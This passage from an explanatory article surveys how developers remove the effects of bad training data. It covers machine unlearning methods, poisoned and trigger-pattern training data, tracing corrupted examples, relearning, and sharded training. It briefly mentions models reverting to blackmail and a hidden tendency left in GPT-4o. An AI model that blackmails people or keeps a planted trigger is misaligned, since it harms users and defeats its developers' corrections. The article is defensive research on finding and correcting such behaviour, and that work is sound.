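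The main risk of adding data is that the old disposition returns in situations the new data do not cover. This happened when Dubiński and colleagues gave realigned models prompts that resembled the original bad data. Neither Tice and colleagues nor Kutasov and colleagues report an equivalent test, which might use prompts written in the style of the science fiction that supposedly caused the problem.

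Adding data is also easier when one answer is clearly right, as with blackmail. For the nurse habit, the developer would need several trial runs to find the right balance, which is practical if each run trains a finished model on only a billion more tokens. The developer would also have to measure the bias again after post-training in each trial, since Olmo 3's bias grew mostly at that stage.

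## Can a trained model forget data that are known to be bad?

Sometimes a developer knows exactly which training data are bad, for instance because an annotator admits to inventing labels. Correction should be easiest in these cases because the source is already known, but the model has already learned from the data, and retraining without them can take as much computation as the original training. Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result by adjusting the trained model instead.

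Because two training runs on the same data differ by chance, the goal is to match the whole range of models that retraining could produce. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual definition. Let *A* be a model retrained without the bad data and *U* the adjusted model. For every set *R* of possible models:

Pr(*A* in *R*) ≤ e^ε · Pr(*U* in *R*) + δ

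The same must hold with *A* and *U* swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, nobody could tell from a model which procedure produced it. Methods for large neural networks rarely come with such a guarantee, so researchers have to test them by experiment.

### The main methods

**Exact unlearning** means deleting the bad data and retraining, at least from the stage where they entered.

**Gradient ascent** reverses the usual training update on the bad data. It changes the weights by +η∇*L* instead of −η∇*L*, which makes those examples less likely. Many versions alternate these steps with ordinary training on good data. IF-GUIDE's penalty on toxic tokens also reverses the sign of the loss.

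**Continued training** on the good data relies on the model gradually forgetting what it learned from the bad data. Some versions update only the last few layers, and others add random noise to each training step.

**Dampening** shrinks the weights that matter most for the bad data, without further training. The best-known version, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), measures a weight's importance by its average squared gradient, *I*. If *I*(bad data) is more than α times *I*(all data), SSD multiplies the weight by λ*I*(all data)/*I*(bad data), capped at 1. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that is 50 times as important for the bad data as for all the data shrinks to a fiftieth of its size.

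### When every bad example is known

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on data poisoning, in which somebody corrupts part of the training data to make a model misbehave. They used an image classifier trained on the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10, and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights fine-tuned to judge film reviews. They gave each method the full list of corrupted examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training, then compared the results with a model retrained without those examples.

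One kind of corruption lowers accuracy on all images, so the gap from retraining is easy to see. The table gives the image classifier's accuracy on new photographs.

| Correction | 750 corrupted images | 1,250 corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Continued training, all layers | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Continued training, last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
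| Last layers retrained from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Full retraining | 89.2% | 89.2% |

SCRUB trains the model to move away from its old answers on the bad data and keep its old answers on other data. Continued training of all layers closed 80–87% of the gap, while gradient ascent left the model guessing among ten classes.

Continued training usually failed to remove subtler corruption, which causes errors only on chosen images or on reviews containing a certain word. The model's overall accuracy stayed high, so a developer who checked only that would have thought the correction had worked. Gradient ascent removed some of this corruption from the image classifier but lowered its accuracy by well over ten points, and it produced no similar improvement in GPT-2. None of the eight methods removed every kind of corruption.

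Pawelczyk and colleagues also looked for traces that do not affect behaviour. They added faint random noise to some training images, recorded it, and measured how strongly the trained model's gradients still matched it. The average match should be about 0 for a model trained without the noise. In one test it fell from 0.35 before unlearning to 0.23 after noisy continued training. Most of the methods had appeared to work on a standard test of whether a model retains information about particular examples.

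They offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler linear models. Corrupted examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, and in directions that the good data barely affect. Suppose a model predicts *ax*₁ + *bx*₂, where *x*₁ describes the object in a photograph and *x*₂ marks a pattern found only in corrupted images. With squared error, the gradient for *b* is the prediction error times *x*₂. Since *x*₂ is 0 in every good image, training on good images never changes *b*. Retraining avoids the problem because *b* never leaves its starting value.

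An ordinary bias may be easier to train away than a planted pattern. Good data mention nurses often, so further training on them affects the weights behind the model's bias about nurses. Data poisoning is closer to a worst case, because an attacker designs the examples to have an unusual effect.

### Why gradient ascent harms related knowledge

The earlier example of fitting an average shows what goes wrong with ascent. The numbers 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 have a mean of 4, and retraining without one of the 10s gives 2.5. Suppose a developer instead minimises the squared error on the four good numbers minus the squared error on the unwanted 10. The unwanted 10 cancels the 10 that should stay, so the answer is 0, which is further from 2.5 than the original 4 was.

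In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) prove that the same thing can happen in logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, when the data to forget resemble the data to keep. Combining ascent on the data to forget with ordinary training on the data to keep can then move the model away from the retrained one from the first step, so stopping early does not help. They also construct a small example in which further training on the good data cannot repair the damage.

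Ascent also goes beyond forgetting, because it trains the model to fail on the data being removed. A model retrained without a random tenth of its cat photographs would still recognise most of the cats in them, because it learned from the other photographs. For the nurse habit, ascent on 10,000 traced documents could damage the model's knowledge of hospitals, and even its grammar.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested how often ascent works by comparing 100 unlearned image classifiers with 100 retrained ones for each setting. Most settings either changed the model little or broke it. When the task was to forget ten random photographs, some runs seemed to succeed, but only with the right learning rate and stopping point, and a developer would need the retrained model to find them. In one of the better cases, forgetting 0.2% of the data took about a quarter of the computing needed for retraining.

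### When only some of the bad data are known

A developer who finds bad data by checking a random sample will miss most of them. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this case with two kinds of corruption. In one, they added a small pattern to some images and gave them all the same wrong label, so that the model learned to give that label to any image with the pattern. In the other, they swapped labels between two classes, such as maples and oaks. They then ran each unlearning method with between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images identified.

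When the pattern corrupted 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images), retraining brought no improvement until the researchers had identified at least 80% of those images. Even at 80%, retraining did not remove the effect, because the model could relearn the pattern from the remaining 100 images. For data with swapped labels, retraining helped steadily more as the researchers identified more of the mislabeled examples.

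SSD did almost the reverse. It removed the effect of the pattern when only 10% of the corrupted images were known, but did nothing to reduce the effect of the swapped labels.

Retraining and SSD can differ this much because they remove different things. Retraining removes the influence of particular examples, which Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining". They reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour that those examples represent. Retraining without 50 of 500 bad images is perfect untraining, but the model still trains on the other 450. SSD changes the weights directly, without training on the remaining images. If the model learned the same thing from all 500 images through the same weights, 50 are enough to find those weights.

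This works only if the behaviour depends on a few weights. For the pattern, Goel and colleagues found weights up to about 800 times as important for the bad images as for the rest. For the swapped labels, no weight was even 200 times as important, and the effect was spread more evenly across the weights. A social stereotype is probably more like the swapped labels, since it involves words and concepts that the model uses all the time.

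SSD also lowered accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 images by an average of 8.9 percentage points in the pattern test, while retraining raised it slightly. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) refines SSD by changing how it estimates importance and chooses its settings. Across tests in which between one and all of the corrupted images were known, the refined version corrected an average of 93.7% of the affected predictions, compared with 83.4% for SSD and 40.7% for retraining. It lowered accuracy by 1.4%, compared with 5.7% for SSD.

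Knowing that an answer is wrong is more useful to a developer when there are only two options. On medical scans labelled as showing cancer or not, Goel and colleagues found that SCRUB worked well even when they had identified few of the bad examples, because moving the model away from the wrong label moves it towards the right one. A language model has thousands of possible next words, so pushing it away from a bad answer does not identify a good one.

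### From one wrong output to the bad data

A developer may know only that the model has made a strange mistake. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from one affected image and work back to the corrupted training data:

1. Use EK-FAC to score every training image's influence on the mistaken prediction.
2. Blur, rotate or recolour the affected image, pair it with a random label, and calculate the scores again.
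3. Repeat this with many different changes.
4. Flag the training images whose scores fall sharply almost every time.
5. Retrain without the flagged images.

The changes break the link between the affected image and the corrupted data, so the corrupted images' scores fall sharply. The good images' scores show no consistent pattern.

The team tried three kinds of corruption on each of two sets of photographs. They counted a correction as successful if the attack then worked on fewer than 5% of affected test images. Δ-Influence succeeded in all six cases, while ordinary EK-FAC scores succeeded in three.

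It also flagged many good images. In one case it found 99% of 500 corrupted images, but only 18% of the images it flagged were corrupted, so the developer would delete about 2,800 images to remove fewer than 500 bad ones. Retraining without the flagged images did little harm to accuracy. SCRUB and SSD also removed the corruption when given the flagged images, but they reduced accuracy much more, presumably because they were also removing the effects of the good images.

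In another case, Δ-Influence found only 19% of the corrupted images, yet retraining without them stopped the attack completely. When the researchers removed the other 81% instead, the attack still worked every time. A perfect record of the tampering would have listed all the corrupted images, but only tracing showed which ones the attack depended on. Stopping one of the other attacks, though, required finding nearly every corrupted image.

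Continued training on the unflagged images worked about as well as retraining, which seems to contradict Pawelczyk and colleagues. Both teams used CIFAR-10, the same network architecture and one of the same attacks. The 10% compute limit in the earlier tests may explain part of the difference, but neither paper settles it.

### Does forgotten material come back?

Language models often regain what they seem to have forgotten. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, used a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made it forget ten of the authors, then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets of questions:

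- other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where one was born
- questions asking for the full names of different authors, worded like the forgotten ones

They then asked for the forgotten authors' names. The second set consistently restored more of them than the first, although it never mentioned those authors. For example, after 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set restored nothing, while the second restored names after only a few updates. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent did, but the second set could still restore all of them.

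The names must have remained in the model, because it could not have learned an invented author's name from questions about other people. The result suggests that the model had partly learned to avoid a form of answer, and that training on that form reversed this. Yoon and colleagues found that rewording the questions in many ways before unlearning greatly reduced the problem.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation. It compares a model's internal activity on the same text before and after unlearning. The activity hardly changes in the first two thirds of the layers but differs sharply in the later ones. The model seems to process the text much as before and then steer away from the old answer.

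Forgetting lasts longer with some methods than with others. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests models by fine-tuning them again on the forgotten data. Its own method, DareU, resisted relearning better than gradient ascent did, but less well than retraining. A model trained to reply that it does not know quickly regained the forgotten answers.

Most of this work concerns facts, and biases are harder to test. If a model's stereotype returns after further training, it may have survived the unlearning, or the model may have learned it again from the new text. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies models of facts stored as networks, distinguishes these explanations by giving a retrained model the same further training. If the stereotype returns only in the unlearned model, the unlearning was incomplete.

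### Unlearning or generic fine-tuning?

Generic fine-tuning can leave a hidden tendency too, as it did in GPT-4o after the training on insecure code, though its side effects seem milder than those of gradient ascent or dampening. DPO hardly affected Pythia-1B's fluency, whereas ascent often made image classifiers useless. But these results come from different models and measures. No published study appears to have corrected the same bias in a language model both ways, with the same amount of compute, and then checked which correction survived further training.

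The two approaches also overlap, because continued training on good data, one of the better unlearning methods in these experiments, is close to generic fine-tuning. The developer uses knowledge of the source only to exclude the bad examples. Fast Model Debiasing, the earlier correction for classifiers, could work even without that knowledge.

### Training with removal in mind

Retraining takes less computation if the developer prepares for it. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes SISA, a method from 2021 that splits the training data into parts called shards. The developer trains a separate model on each shard and combines the models' predictions, for example by a vote. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

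The saving depends on where the bad examples are. If *k* of them are scattered at random over *m* shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is:

*m*[1 − (1 − 1/*m*)^*k*]

With 20 shards, the developer has to retrain one shard to remove one bad example, about eight to remove ten, and nearly all 20 to remove 100. But if the developer keeps each supplier's data in one shard, 10,000 bad examples from one supplier affect only that shard. A record of provenance is useful here, provided the developer has it before training starts.

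Saved copies of the model can help in a similar way. If the developer uses a doubtful dataset only in the last tenth of training, they can return to the copy saved just before that point and repeat only that tenth.

A developer could also keep what the model learns from each source in a removable module. LoRA already allows this for a single round of fine-tuning, because removing its added weights restores the earlier model exactly. This gets harder once the developer trains the model further, because the later changes may depend on the module, or the model may learn the module's habits from answers produced with it.

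Each model in SISA learns from only a fraction of the data, and exact methods often lose accuracy as a result. The survey also points out that sharding is impractical once a model has been trained in the usual way. These designs would also do little about a stereotype present in every shard, because retraining the model for one shard would leave the stereotype in the others.

Even a developer who did not plan for removal can benefit from a record of the order of training. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that when a model is trained in stages, their order affects what happens during unlearning. Two models trained on the same documents in different orders may therefore need different corrections. A method that uses only the bad data and ignores the order can't reliably match the result of retraining without those data.
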